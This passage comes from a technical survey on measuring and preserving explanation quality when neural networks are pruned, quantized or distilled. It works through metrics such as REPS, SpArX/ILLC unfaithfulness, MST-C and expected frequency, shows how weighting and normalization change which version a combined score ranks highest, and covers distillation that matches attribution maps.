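Oddly, the 4-bit LLaMA did worse than the version that was also pruned, mainly because its MATH score fell from 17.7 to 0.2. The pruned version scored 10.5, and a different 4-bit method without pruning scored 16.8, so precision alone can't explain the drop. A developer should investigate such a result before using it in a ranking.

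Sr also depends on how the benchmark results are combined. Dividing the totals gives LLaMA's 4-bit version an Sr of 0.74, whereas averaging the retention on each benchmark would give 0.59, because the near-total loss on MATH would count as much as the small losses elsewhere. Laborde and colleagues considered both methods and chose the totals.

Without pruning, √p is zero, so the joint SrCr of every model that is only quantized is also zero. Laborde and colleagues therefore score such models with a separate formula that omits √p, but scores from the two formulas can't be ranked together. For example, LLaMA's 4-bit version scores 0.37 under the separate formula, while the version that is also pruned scores 0.20 under the original one, even though the pruned version answered more questions correctly and is smaller in theory.

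The square root is also a choice. Laborde and colleagues used it because p itself would have favoured sparsity levels at which they had seen models degrade. This sensibly reflects their experience, but it means the score can't serve as independent evidence that moderate pruning is best.

None of this measures explanation quality. Laborde and colleagues quantized their models with GPTQ, which was also used to make the 4-bit Qwen2.5-14B whose self-explanations did badly on the biasing-features test. A score based on correct answers could easily miss a change in the quality of self-explanations.

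### REPS

Between a model's answers and its explanations lie its internal representations, the patterns of activity in its layers. Shinde and Sharma, in *Do Coresets, Pruning, and Quantization Preserve Neural Network Representations?*, combine four properties of these patterns in a score called REPS, with a weight for each component:

- effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which a layer's activity varies
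- neuron aliveness, the extent to which neurons still respond to inputs
- class separation, how far apart the network keeps examples of different classes
- similarity of eigenvalue decay, which compares how quickly the variation falls off from the strongest direction to the weakest

The standard formula for effective rank is exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ), where pᵢ is the share of the total variation that lies along direction i. If four directions each have 25% of the variation, the effective rank is 4. If one direction has 97% and the other three have 1% each, it is about 1.2. A layer can thus keep all its neurons and still lose most of the variety in its activity.

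On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, REPS had a correlation of 0.988 with the drop in accuracy after compression, compared with 0.141 for weight similarity. Shinde and Sharma present this as a strength, but it also weakens the case for REPS, which they introduced to capture changes that accuracy misses. The accuracy drop alone accounts for about 98% of the variation in REPS across the tested networks, so REPS adds little information.

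A few badly damaged networks can produce a high correlation by themselves. A more useful test would cover only networks that have lost almost no accuracy, since those are the ones a developer might deploy. Shinde and Sharma also break the results down by layer, which, unlike overall accuracy, could help a developer find where the damage began.

REPS can stay the same while the explanation changes completely. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, the original model outputs x₁, and the compressed one outputs x₂. The two models' activations are identical on every example, so any preservation score computed from them will be perfect. But the attributions are (1, 0) for the original model and (0, 1) for the compressed one, which have a cosine similarity of 0.

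### When the small network is the explanation

Unlike the methods discussed so far, SpArX uses the compressed model itself as the explanation. It turns a trained network into a much smaller one meant to show people how the large one works. Kim and Lee (2025), in *ILLC*, describe the method and propose an improvement. Both apply to multi-layer perceptrons, simple networks in which every neuron in a layer connects to every neuron in the next.

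SpArX runs a dataset through the network and records how strongly each hidden neuron responds to each example. It then groups the neurons in each layer that respond alike and merges each group into one neuron. The merged neuron gets the average of the group's incoming weights and the sum of the group's outgoing weights. People can read the result as an argument in which each merged neuron supports the neurons it connects to with a positive weight and attacks those it connects to with a negative one.

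Suppose two hidden neurons receive the same input x. One responds with 1.0·x and the other with 1.2·x, and the output is 0.5 times the first response plus 0.3 times the second. For x = 1, the output is 0.5 + 0.36 = 0.86. Merging the two into one neuron that responds with 1.1·x and has an outgoing weight of 0.8 changes the output to 0.88.

Kim and Lee use two measures of what the merger has changed. Input-output unfaithfulness adds up the squared differences between the two networks' outputs:

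Σₓ Σᵥ (Oᵥ(x) − O′ᵥ(x))²,

where O and O′ are the outputs of the large and the small network, v runs over the output neurons and x over the examples. Structural unfaithfulness does the same for the hidden neurons, comparing each one's response with that of the merged neuron that replaced it. In the example, input-output unfaithfulness is 0.02² = 0.0004 and structural unfaithfulness is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02. The output hardly changed because the two errors inside the network mostly cancelled.

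For explaining a single prediction, there are local versions of both measures, in which examples close to the one in question count more.

SpArX groups the neurons in every layer by their responses in the original network. But merging the first layer slightly changes the inputs to the second, and errors can build up. ILLC, an improvement on SpArX, merges one layer, runs the data through the partly merged network again and groups the next layer's neurons by their new responses.

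Kim and Lee compared the two on a breast-cancer dataset with 569 samples and 30 measurements of cell nuclei per sample. The table shows their results for networks with 100 neurons per layer at a compression rate of 80%. Lower values are better throughout.

| Hidden layers | Input-output unfaithfulness, all layers at once | Input-output unfaithfulness, ILLC | Structural unfaithfulness, all layers at once | Structural unfaithfulness, ILLC |
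|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 10 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 20 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |

In the ten-layer network, ILLC lowered input-output unfaithfulness by 59% but structural unfaithfulness by only 7%, so the small network became much better at reproducing the answers but only slightly better at reproducing the steps. The structural figure matters more for an explanation that is supposed to show the reasoning.

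Kim and Lee describe the improvement in outputs for the 20-layer network as 26%, but a drop from 0.0131 to 0.0104 is 21%. With 500 neurons per layer, the two methods were almost equal. ILLC usually did better on the local measures too, but for the 20-layer network with 100 neurons per layer, local structural unfaithfulness rose slightly, from 0.5459 to 0.5517. Kim and Lee give no range over repeated training runs, so the smallest differences could be due to chance.

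The third measure, "cognitive complexity", is meant to capture how hard the small network is to read. It multiplies the numbers of merged neurons in the hidden layers:

Ω = K₁ × K₂ × … × K_d,

where K₁ is the number in the first hidden layer and d is the number of hidden layers. If compression leaves 20 merged neurons in each layer, Ω is 20⁵ = 3.2 million for the five-layer network and about 10²⁶ for the 20-layer one. Kim and Lee interpret Ω as an indicator of how many intermediate nodes a person has to look at, but those number only 100 and 400. The product counts the possible routes through the hidden layers. By either count, the 20-layer network is far too complicated for a doctor to follow.

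Kim and Lee do not merge the three measures into one number. They compare the two methods at the same compression rate, so they don't need a rule for how much faithfulness to give up for a simpler explanation.

The measures mean different things depending on which network the developer deploys. If the large network stays in use, the small one saves no memory, and its unfaithfulness indicates how far people can trust it as an explanation of the large one. If the small network replaces the large one, the explanation is exact by definition, because it is the deployed network itself. Unfaithfulness then measures only how far the small network's behaviour has moved from the original's, and it remains an open question whether anyone can understand the small network.

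### Compact heat maps

For heat maps, compactness describes the map itself and is unrelated to the number of weights in the model. The usual measures count the pixels given any importance or calculate how evenly importance is spread across pixels. Neither depends on where the pixels are, so four bright pixels in a block score the same as four in the corners of the picture.

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure called MST-C that does depend on position. They take the fifth of the pixels with the largest values, positive or negative, and draw the smallest convex outline that contains them all. They also connect the pixels with the shortest possible network of lines, known as a minimum spanning tree. The score is

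MST-C = C · (1/√A) · (n/L),

where A is the area inside the outline, n is the number of selected pixels, L is the total length of the lines and C is a constant, the length of the image's diagonal. Higher scores mean a more compact map.

Four pixels in a block, each one unit from its neighbours, have A = 1 and L = 3, so the score before multiplying by C is 1 × 4/3 ≈ 1.33. If the same four pixels form a square with sides of 10, A is 100 and L is 30, so it falls to 0.1 × 4/30 ≈ 0.013. Moving the pixels ten times further apart lowers the score a hundredfold.

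On 250 photos from PASCAL VOC 2012, the explanation method had a larger effect than the network.

| Explanation method | ResNet34 | VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 265 | 198 |
| Integrated Gradients | 116 | 118 |
| SHAP (a gradient-based approximation) | 116 | 118 |

Grad-CAM's high scores come largely from its coarse grid, which produces large, smooth patches whatever the network has learned. Mesgari and colleagues also found an artefact that raises the score. With one version of layer-wise relevance propagation, the shortcut connections in ResNet34 left isolated clusters in the maps, which MST-C counted as greater compactness. They stress that MST-C measures a map's legibility and is entirely unrelated to its correctness.

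This makes MST-C risky as the explanation half of a combined score. A developer could raise the total by switching from Integrated Gradients to Grad-CAM without changing the network. Distilling a ResNet into a student with a different architecture could also change the score of Grad-CAM maps, for reasons mostly unrelated to the student's size.

Another limit that matters for compression is that the measure always selects a fifth of the pixels. If pruning concentrated nearly all of a map's weight in one small spot, the selection would still include thousands of pixels with almost no weight, and their positions could dominate the score. MST-C therefore complements a count of the important pixels but can't replace it.

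#### Smoother maps and what they lose

Simplifying a gradient map afterwards, as SmoothGrad does, may make it easier to read. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues, 2025) argues that smoothing also conceals how the network responds to very fine detail, sometimes to single pixels, because the speckle in the map reflects that sensitivity rather than noise.

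Their measure of explanation complexity treats a map as a sum of waves. Broad patches of light and dark are waves of low frequency, and speckle consists of waves of high frequency. "Expected frequency" weights the strength S of the waves at each frequency ω by the frequency itself:

EF = ∫ ω · S(ω) dω.

Suppose a map has waves of strength 9 at frequency 2 and waves of strength 1 at frequency 50. Its expected frequency is 2 × 9 + 50 × 1 = 68. Smoothing that removes the frequency-50 waves lowers it to 18.

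The explanation gap measures faithfulness as the difference in expected frequency between the smoothed map and the plain gradient. The smoothed map is treated as the explanation of a smoother substitute for the network. In the example, the gap is 68 − 18 = 50.

The trade-off in the title is therefore partly true by definition, because for a given network, every unit of complexity that smoothing removes from the map adds one unit to the gap. The gap also contains no information about which parts of the picture the map highlights. A mirror image of a gradient map has the same expected frequency as the original, so its gap is zero, even though it highlights the wrong side of the picture.

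In Yeh and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, smoothing hardly changed the infidelity of gradient maps. The two findings are compatible because Yeh and colleagues tested the maps by removing patches of the image. This test depends on the sum of the map's values inside each patch, which cancels much of the speckle. Smoothing loses information about single pixels, but that matters little to someone who wants to know which spot on a leaf affected the prediction.

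Expected frequency, like infidelity, depends on the scale of a map's values, which is a weakness when a developer compares two models. Halving every value in a map cuts the strength of its waves to a quarter, and under the formula above the score falls by the same factor. Scaling all maps to the same total strength before comparing the models would solve the problem.

Most image networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass on positive inputs unchanged, creating a sharp corner at zero. Mehrpanah and colleagues also tried changing the network instead of the map, by rounding off this corner to different degrees. They trained networks with the same architecture, using ten random seeds for each of four image datasets. Rounder corners tended to lower the expected frequency of the plain gradient map. These maps are simpler without any smoothing afterwards, so they have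 no explanation gap.

All the networks trained on the same images had the same number of weights, so a network can have simpler explanations without being smaller. This comparison doesn't show whether making a network smaller also simplifies its explanations. *Smaller is Better* argues that pruning makes the function a network computes smoother. A direct test would be to measure the expected frequency of plain gradient maps before and after pruning, with the maps scaled as above.

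### The ingredients side by side

Xpression is the only entry in the table that combines a model's size with the faithfulness of its attributions. The measures for SpArX and ILLC are similar, but in those cases the smaller network is itself the explanation. No row covers both the preservation and the faithfulness of the compressed model's attributions, so a developer who needs both has to use at least two measures.

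| Score or measures | Model size | Explanation complexity | Preservation | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xpression | Yes, as efficiency | No | No | Yes, infidelity relative to the original model's |
| PE-score | No | No | Yes, SSIM and IoU of class activation maps | No |
| SrCr | Yes, sparsity and bits per weight | No | No, only of benchmark results | No |
| REPS | No | No | No, only of internal representations | No |
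| SpArX and ILLC measures (three separate figures) | Yes, number of merged neurons | Yes, the same number | No | Yes, of the small network as an explanation of the large one |
| MST-C | No | Yes, how tightly the important pixels cluster | No | No |
| Expected frequency and explanation gap (two separate figures) | No | Yes, amount of fine detail | No | In part, loss of fine detail only |

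## Checking a combined score and choosing without one

Developers can also build their own combined score from any measures they have. A single score helps when there are too many versions to study individually. If each of ResNet-18's 18 main layers can use either 4 or 8 bits, there are 2¹⁸ = 262,144 possible versions. An automated search through them needs a single number to determine whether each change is an improvement. A combined score also adds explanation quality to comparisons that would otherwise include only size and accuracy.

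The OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), a guide to indexes that rank countries, lists similar advantages, along with the danger that an index hides a serious failing in one area. Even when only two versions of one network are compared, the choice of formula can change which one scores higher.

### Two versions, two winners

The scores in this example are illustrative, not published metrics. They use the LIME correlations that Rabbi and colleagues reported for ResNet-18, 0.825 at 8 bits and 0.556 at 4 bits. The original model uses 32 bits per weight, so the nominal compression ratios are 4 and 8. Quantization therefore saves 1 − 1/4 = 0.75 of the original's size at 8 bits and 1 − 1/8 = 0.875 at 4 bits.

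| Illustrative score | 8 bits | 4 bits | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of correlation and share saved | 0.788 | 0.716 | 8 bits |
| Correlation × share saved | 0.62 | 0.49 | 8 bits |
| Correlation × compression ratio | 3.30 | 4.45 | 4 bits |

The share saved and the compression ratio describe the same two files, but going from 8 to 4 bits doubles the ratio and raises the share saved by only a sixth. If the score uses the ratio, the 4-bit version wins as long as its correlation is above about 0.41, half that of the 8-bit version.

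The average gives both terms a weight of 0.5. With a weight of w for the explanation, the score is

w · correlation + (1 − w) · share saved.

With LIME, the 8-bit version's correlation is 0.269 higher than the 4-bit version's, and its share saved is 0.125 lower. If w is the weight on correlation, the 8-bit version scores higher when 0.269w > 0.125(1 − w), or when w is above about 0.32. With Grad-CAM, the correlations are 0.878 for 8 bits and 0.715 for 4 bits, and the threshold rises to about 0.43. A developer who gave explanations a weight of 0.4 would therefore choose 8 bits after testing with LIME and 4 bits after testing with Grad-CAM.

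The choice changes again if the score measures faithfulness instead of preservation, replacing the correlation with the insertion–deletion gap, where larger is better. For LIME, the gap was 0.086 at both 8 and 4 bits, so 4 bits scores higher whenever the explanation's weight is below 1. For Grad-CAM, the gap was 0.266 at 8 bits and 0.254 at 4 bits, so 8 bits scores higher only if the explanation's weight is above 0.91.

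The size term is uncertain too, because the ratios of 4 and 8 are nominal. Das and colleagues found that pruning a language model could make the deployed file 21–49% larger, because the pruned layers no longer fitted the fixed blocks in which the file format packs weights. Together with longer answers, this made the model up to 3.4 times slower on a Raspberry Pi. They also describe a project in which an 8-bit object detector ran on a microcontroller but the 4-bit version ran only in simulation, because the chip had no software for 4-bit arithmetic. If a device had to store each of ResNet-18's 4-bit weights in 8 bits, the real ratio would be 4, not 8. Correlation times ratio would then be 2.22 for the 4-bit version, and the 8-bit version would score higher.

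### What a combined score can hide

In a weighted average, a large saving can make up for a bad explanation. The OECD points out that people usually choose weights to show how important each measure is, but in an average the weights set how much of one measure makes up for a loss in another. With equal weights, saving another 10% of the original's size makes up for losing 0.1 of correlation. At 4 bits, EfficientNet-B0's LIME maps have a correlation of only 0.109 with the original's, but the size saving is 87.5%, so the average is (0.109 + 0.875)/2 ≈ 0.49. The uncompressed network scores 0.50 because its maps match perfectly but it saves nothing.

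Multiplying the terms makes it harder for a high value in one to offset a very low value in another. But if the size term is the fraction of the network's size that compression removes, the uncompressed network scores zero, however good its explanations are.

Equal weights are also a choice, and they can favor one property if several of the measures capture it. Suppose a developer averages correlation, SSIM, IoU and the share of size saved for ResNet-18's LIME maps. Three of the four measure preservation, so preservation gets 75% of the weight. The 8-bit version's lead grows from 0.07 to 0.15, although the two extra measures come from the same maps and largely repeat the first.

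#### When the other candidates decide the winner

Measures with different units need a common scale before anyone can average them. Min–max normalization is a common method:

normalized value = (value − lowest among the candidates) / (highest among the candidates − lowest among the candidates).

Normalization gives the best candidate on each measure a 1 and the worst a 0, so each candidate's score depends on which others are in the comparison. The table shows the equal-weight average for ResNet-18 after normalizing both the LIME correlation and the share saved. The 2-bit version is invented, with a correlation of 0.10 and a compression ratio of 16.

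| Versions in the comparison | Score at 8 bits | Score at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| 8 bits and 4 bits | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| The same two and the uncompressed original | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| The same two and the invented 2-bit version | 0.50 | 0.65 |

When there are only two candidates and each wins on one measure, they always tie, however large or small the differences. Adding the original model makes the 8-bit version win, and adding a nearly useless 2-bit version makes the 4-bit version win. Fixed reference points avoid this problem. For size, a score of zero could represent the largest file that fits on the device, and for preservation it could represent the similarity between two unrelated maps.

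#### When the original was poor

A score relative to the original model depends on how good the original was. MobileNetV2's insertion–deletion gap for LIME was 2.7 times as large at 8 bits as before quantization. VGG19's gap hardly changed, with a ratio of 0.96. Ranking by these ratios would put MobileNetV2 far ahead, mainly because its original maps were so poor.

A preservation score has the opposite weakness. If the original network's maps are wrong, a compressed model can get a perfect score by reproducing the errors.

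#### When the score becomes the target

A score can also rise without any improvement in the explanations. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, showed this for comprehensiveness, the test that removes the words an explanation selected. On film reviews, they raised one explanation method's comprehensiveness from 0.18 to 0.89 by changing how the model responded to reviews with missing words, which ordinary users never submit. The model's predictions and explanations for the original reviews stayed the same. With the same change, randomly selected words scored 0.65, higher than the 0.38 LIME scored without it.

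Hsia and colleagues set out to inflate the score. An automatic search could inflate it by accident, because it keeps whichever version scores best. If one version's output changes more when words are missing, the search can select it even though its explanations are no better.

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022), in *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, looked for this effect in a public ranking of question-answering systems. The ranking's combined score depends on the answer and on how well the sentences a system gives as evidence match those people marked. Schuff and colleagues had 75 people rate the output of ten real systems and five artificial ones. Across successive 12-month periods, the correlation between the combined score and the ratings fell from moderately positive to weak or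 even negative.

This fits Goodhart's law but is not strong evidence for it. With ten real systems and five raters for each, the correlation for any one period depends on very few systems. Schuff and colleagues suggest that using several scores could have slowed the decline, but they argue that averaging them would not help because qualities can matter independently.

### Set a minimum, then choose the smallest

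One alternative is to decide how good the explanations must be before considering size. A developer can do this in four steps:

1. Choose the measures that match the purpose, such as preservation for a hospital that has checked the original's maps, and set a minimum for each before seeing the results.
2. Set a minimum for accuracy as well.
3. Discard every version that misses any of the minimums.
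4. Choose the smallest remaining version, or the fastest if speed matters more.

The next table applies this to the networks that Rabbi and colleagues tested. The sizes are approximate. They assume the standard versions of these networks, which have 3.5 million to 144 million weights, with each weight taking one byte at 8 bits and half a byte at 4.

| Version | Size, MB | LIME correlation with its original | Does a smaller version match or beat its correlation? |
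|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2, 4 bits | 1.8 | 0.284 | No |
| EfficientNet-B0, 4 bits | 2.6 | 0.109 | Yes |
| MobileNetV2, 8 bits | 3.5 | 0.384 | No |
| EfficientNet-B0, 8 bits | 5.3 | 0.228 | Yes |
| ResNet-18, 4 bits | 5.8 | 0.556 | No |
| ResNet-18, 8 bits | 11.7 | 0.825 | No |
| DenseNet161, 4 bits | 14.3 | 0.984 | No |
| DenseNet161, 8 bits | 28.7 | 0.987 | No |
| VGG19, 4 bits | 71.8 | 0.831 | Yes |
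| VGG19, 8 bits | 143.7 | 0.963 | Yes |

The developer chooses ResNet-18 at 8 bits if the minimum correlation is 0.80, and DenseNet161 at 4 bits, which takes only 2.6 MB more, if it is 0.95. The developer could not find this second option from the compression ratio alone, because the ratio compares each network only with its own original.

Setting a minimum still takes judgement, and a small difference can decide whether a version passes. But a version that falls below the minimum fails no matter how much memory it saves. The correlation between two uncompressed training runs and the smallest change that the intended users would notice can both help in setting the minimum.

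The average correlation can also reach the minimum while many individual maps fall below it. ResNet-18's Grad-CAM maps at 8 bits have a higher average correlation than its LIME maps (0.878 against 0.825), but they vary much more from image to image, with a standard deviation of 0.159 against 0.048. A stricter rule could require the maps for 95% of the images to reach the minimum. If no compressed version passes, the developer can compress less, try another network or keep the original.

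### Keep every version that nothing else beats

Sometimes nobody can set a minimum in advance, for instance because the users don't yet know how much explanation quality they would give up for a smaller app. The developer can then discard only the versions that are dominated, meaning that some other version is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. The remaining versions form the Pareto front.

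With two measures, the developer can find the front by sorting the versions from smallest to largest and keeping each one whose correlation is higher than that of every smaller version. In the table, this leaves both versions of MobileNetV2, ResNet-18 and DenseNet161. It excludes EfficientNet-B0 because MobileNetV2 at 4 bits is smaller than either EfficientNet-B0 version and preserves the maps better. The front needs no weights, and it shows how much the correlation rises with each increase in size. For example, doubling DenseNet161's size from 14.3 to 28.7 MB raises the correlation by 0.003, which few developers would consider worthwhile.

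Someone still has to choose a version from the front, which can become too long to help. Adding accuracy as a third measure would put VGG19 back on the front if it were more accurate than DenseNet161. With enough measures, almost every version is best at something and so stays on the front.

A Pareto front and a combined score can also be used together. *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?* (2026) does this for a related problem, language models that write shorter reasoning before they answer. It uses a front to show the trade-off between reasoning length and measures such as how often the model refuses harmful requests, and a score relative to each model's own uncompressed baseline to compare different base models.

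### A blank map on the front

A Pareto front can include a useless explanation. Dehghani, Thakker and colleagues, in *Human-Centered Explainable AI for TinyML Edge Devices* (August 2026), found this when choosing heat maps for a skin-lesion classifier intended for a microcontroller. They kept the network the same and varied only the map, testing 67 configurations on 2,004 images. Some configurations reduced the map to a coarser grid, some kept only its highest values, and some turned it into black and white.

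They measured faithfulness with a composite fidelity score, the average of three results after min–max normalization across the 67 configurations. For stability, they used SSIM to compare each image's map with the maps for three slightly shifted and noisy copies of the image. The table shows the effect of reducing the map from a 7 × 7 grid to a single cell, which gives the whole image one value.

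| Measure | 7 × 7 cells | One cell | Better if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion area | 0.9745 | 1.3724 | Lower |
| Insertion area | 1.9960 | 1.4381 | Higher |
| Average drop in the class score during deletion | 1.3302 | 0.9333 | Higher |
| Composite fidelity | 0.9397 | 0.0502 | Higher |
| Stability (SSIM) | 0.8201 | 1.0000 | Higher |

The one-cell map is perfectly stable because it never changes, but it gives no information about where the lesion is. Dehghani and colleagues conclude that nobody should interpret stability without fidelity.

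The composite exaggerates the change. Composite fidelity fell by 95%, while the three results it combines got worse by 28% to 41%. A composite near zero means only that the map was close to the worst of the 67 maps on each result.

The composite also counts the deletion result twice. Deletion area averages the class score that remains as the test removes parts of the image, and the average drop measures how much of that score is lost. The two add up to about 2.305 for every configuration with published figures, so the deletion curve has two thirds of the weight and insertion has one third. Counting deletion once would reverse the order of some maps. A black-and-white map scored 0.784 and a map with 6 × 6 cells scored 0.767, but with equal weights for deletion and insertion they would score about 0.77 and 0.82.

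Normalization also enlarged a small difference in running time. In one timing run, a map that kept only the highest tenth of the values took 0.3% longer to produce than the plain map. But on a cost scale from 0 to 1, based mainly on normalized running time, the plain map scored 0.15, while maps that kept only the highest values scored between 0.46 and 0.62.

Dehghani and colleagues then looked for Pareto fronts on fidelity, stability and cost for three kinds of user. The fronts contained 12 of 45, 13 of 45 and 16 of 55 eligible configurations. Each front included a one-cell map with a fidelity of only 0.0502, because no other map beat its perfect stability. Their final selection rules kept such maps out. The rules required the map with the highest fidelity for a clinical user, and a fidelity of at least 0.70 in the second main choice for the other two. A developer can apply such a minimum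 before drawing the front.

The study doesn't show which map would work best in a clinic. The classifier's accuracy was only 66.77%, the researchers did not time the maps on the microcontroller, and no doctors assessed them.

### Report the measures separately

Reporting separate figures instead of a combined score lets other people apply their own priorities. *Going Beyond Classification Accuracy Metrics in Model Compression* (2020) proposes several figures that developers could publish with a compressed model. These include the test examples on which its prediction differs from the original model's, the change in accuracy for each class, and how closely the two models' attributions match.

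Each figure also needs an estimate of its uncertainty. The standard deviation across images shows how much the explanations vary from one image to another, not how certain the average is. To estimate that, a developer can draw many random samples of the test images, with repeats allowed, and see how much the average changes between samples. If the compression involved training, repeating it with different random seeds shows how much of the difference comes from chance.

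Variation between images can matter even when the averages are clear. According to Rabbi and colleagues, ResNet-18's Grad-CAM correlation dropped by an average of 0.163 from 8 to 4 bits. This was about 0.81 times the standard deviation of the drop, so the standard deviation was about 0.20. In the equal-weight average, 4 bits scores higher than 8 bits on any image where the drop is below 0.125. If the drops follow a bell curve, 4 bits would score higher on about four images in ten, although 8 bits scores higher overall. For LIME, the average drop was 0.269 with a standard deviation of about 0.09, so 4 bits would score higher on only about one image in twenty.

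### Checks before relying on a combined score

An automatic search may still need a combined score. These checks can show whether its ranking is stable enough to use:

- Write down whether the explanation term measures preservation or faithfulness, and make sure that a higher value is better for every term. Adding infidelity without reversing its sign would raise the score of worse explanations.
- Measure file size, memory and running time on the intended device, using the software that will run there.
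- Check accuracy for each class. Das and colleagues had a compressed language model that answered 71% of yes/no questions correctly while giving the same answer to 97 out of 100. Averaged over the two possible answers, its accuracy was only 52.6%, close to guessing.
- Halve the model's outputs and the attributions computed from them, then recalculate. If the combined score improves, it depends on output size and needs a correction.
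- Add candidates whose quality is obvious, such as a blank map, a random map and the maps of a network with random weights. If any of them ranks near the top, the formula is wrong.
- Add and remove other candidates. The order of the remaining ones should not change.
- Vary the weights, replace the average with a product, try another normalization, and leave out each measure in turn. The OECD recommends tests of this kind for any index. Report the range of weights over which the winner stays the same, such as 0.32 to 1 for ResNet-18 at 8 bits with LIME.
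- Repeat the ranking with a second explanation method and with random samples of the test images.
- Keep one faithfulness test and one set of images out of the search, and use them to compare the winner with the runners-up. If the winner leads only on the score that the search optimized, its explanations may be no better than theirs.

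## Compressing a model while keeping its explanations

If no compressed version of a network meets the developer's minimum for explanation quality, the developer can repeat the compression with a training objective that also rewards preserving the explanations. Ordinary retraining doesn't reward this, so it can change the explanations even when the outputs stay the same. For example, the models f = 0.5·x₁ + 0.5·x₂ and g = x₁ give the same output whenever x₁ and x₂ are equal. If the two inputs are equal throughout the training data, ordinary retraining has no basis for favouring f, whose attribution is split between both inputs, over g, whose attribution is entirely to x₁.

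### Matching the attribution maps

Park and colleagues added a penalty to the training that follows pruning or takes place during distillation:

total loss = ordinary training loss + β · ‖M_c/‖M_c‖ − M_o/‖M_o‖‖,

where M_o and M_c are the original and compressed networks' maps for the same image, and β sets the weight of the penalty. The division removes differences in brightness.

At (1, 1), g's attribution is (1, 0), while f's, scaled to length 1, is (0.71, 0.71). The distance between them is 0.77. Training can reduce it by moving weight from x₁ back to x₂, which leaves the predictions on the data and the ordinary loss unchanged as long as the two weights add up to 1. The penalty reaches zero when g equals f again.

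Park and colleagues tried three ways of computing the maps from the last convolutional layer. Suppose this layer has two feature maps, each with two cells. A₁ responds to leaf veins and equals (2, 0), and A₂ responds to rust spots and equals (0, 1). The gradient of the "rust" score is 0.5 for A₁ and 2 for A₂.

| Version | Map | Result in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Sum of the squared feature maps | (4, 1) |
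| Sensitivity-weighted | Grad-CAM: feature maps weighted by their gradients, negative values dropped | (1, 2) |
| Stochastic | The same, with random feature maps left out at each training step | (0, 2) without A₁, (1, 0) without A₂ |

The plain version shows where the network is active, whichever class it predicts. Here it puts most of the weight on the veins, which hardly affect the "rust" score, while the sensitivity-weighted version puts most of it on the spot. Park and colleagues added the random omissions so that the student would not just imitate the teacher's maps superficially.

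The next table repeats the earlier scores for the original and for ordinary distillation, and adds the matched versions of their smallest distilled network (0.29 million weights).

| Training | Prediction score | Localization AUC | Point accuracy | Cosine similarity to the original's maps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original network | 91.83 | 88.79 | 80.21 | – |
| Ordinary distillation | 76.91 | 78.74 | 67.26 | 0.563 |
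| With plain matching | 79.56 | 81.99 | 78.49 | 0.652 |
| With sensitivity-weighted matching | 80.14 | 87.88 | 79.59 | 0.813 |
| With stochastic matching | 80.86 | 88.06 | 79.12 | 0.842 |

Stochastic matching raised the AUC from 78.74 to 88.06, almost the original model's level. Most of the gain over plain matching came from the gradient weights, and the random omissions added only 0.18. The random omissions may not have improved preservation at all. The published distance between the maps corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.81, so the reported 0.842 is probably a misprint. In the two larger students, stochastic matching gave slightly lower similarity than the sensitivity-weighted version.

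The matched students also predicted better, which could explain part of the improvement in their maps. An ImageNet experiment by Park and colleagues separates the two effects. With 60% of the weights pruned, stochastic matching raised the AUC from 76.01 to 80.88 while accuracy stayed at 73.3%.

The penalty works only if compression includes training, so it can't repair a network after post-training quantization. Park and colleagues expected it to work for quantization with fine-tuning, but they tested only pruning and distillation.

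### Explanation-enhanced distillation

Parchami-Araghi, Böhle and colleagues (2024), in *Good Teachers Explain*, proposed a similar objective called e²KD:

total loss = distillation loss + λ · (1 − cosine similarity of the two explanations).

Both explanations are for the class the teacher predicts. For maps scaled to length 1, the cosine determines the distance, so this penalty favours the same maps as Park and colleagues' does. Unlike their method, e²KD can use any explanation that has gradients, without pairing layers of the two networks. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used Grad-CAM for ordinary networks and also tested B-cos networks, whose design lets the weights they apply to an input serve as the explanation.

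They call distillation "faithful" if the student works like its teacher, which is different from an explanation being faithful to its own model. They set three criteria:

- The student should give the same label as the teacher on as many images as possible, even if little training data is available.
- It should learn to use the right features from a teacher that uses them.
- Its explanations should keep the useful properties of the teacher's.

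For the first criterion, they distilled a ResNet-34 into a ResNet-18 on ImageNet. With 50 images per class, the explanation term raised agreement with the teacher from 55.5% to 61.7%, and accuracy from 49.8% to 54.9%. With the full dataset, agreement rose only from 81.2% to 81.6%, and accuracy stayed at 71.8%. The explanations seem to make up for having less training data.

The second test used photos of birds. In the training photos, water birds appear over water and land birds over land, so a student can learn the task from the background alone. In the test photos, the backgrounds were swapped. The teacher had been given extra training to rely on the bird. Across four student architectures, accuracy on the test photos was 20.5% to 27.5% with ordinary distillation and 32.2% to 37.8% with e²KD.

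That is a real improvement, but guessing between two classes would give 50%, so the students must still have relied heavily on the background. The teacher was right on at most 65% of the photos, since one ordinary student was right on 20.5% and disagreed with the teacher on 44.5%.

For the third criterion, they used a teacher trained to concentrate its explanations inside boxes that people had drawn around objects. The share of the explanation inside the box was 75.7% for the teacher, 60.1% for an ordinary student and 71.1% for an e²KD student. Matching the teacher's explanations also transferred a property to a different architecture. A vision transformer, which cuts the picture into patches of 16 × 16 pixels, normally gives explanations that change when the picture shifts by a few pixels. After e²KD with a convolutional teacher, its explanations responded to shifts much as the teacher's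 did.

Generating the teacher's explanation at every training step takes a lot of compute. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues also tried generating each explanation only once, then cropping and flipping it along with its image. With 50 images per class and a B-cos teacher, this raised the student's accuracy from 33.4% to 38.7%. Regenerating the explanations at every step raised it to 45.4%.

### Matching the outputs alone

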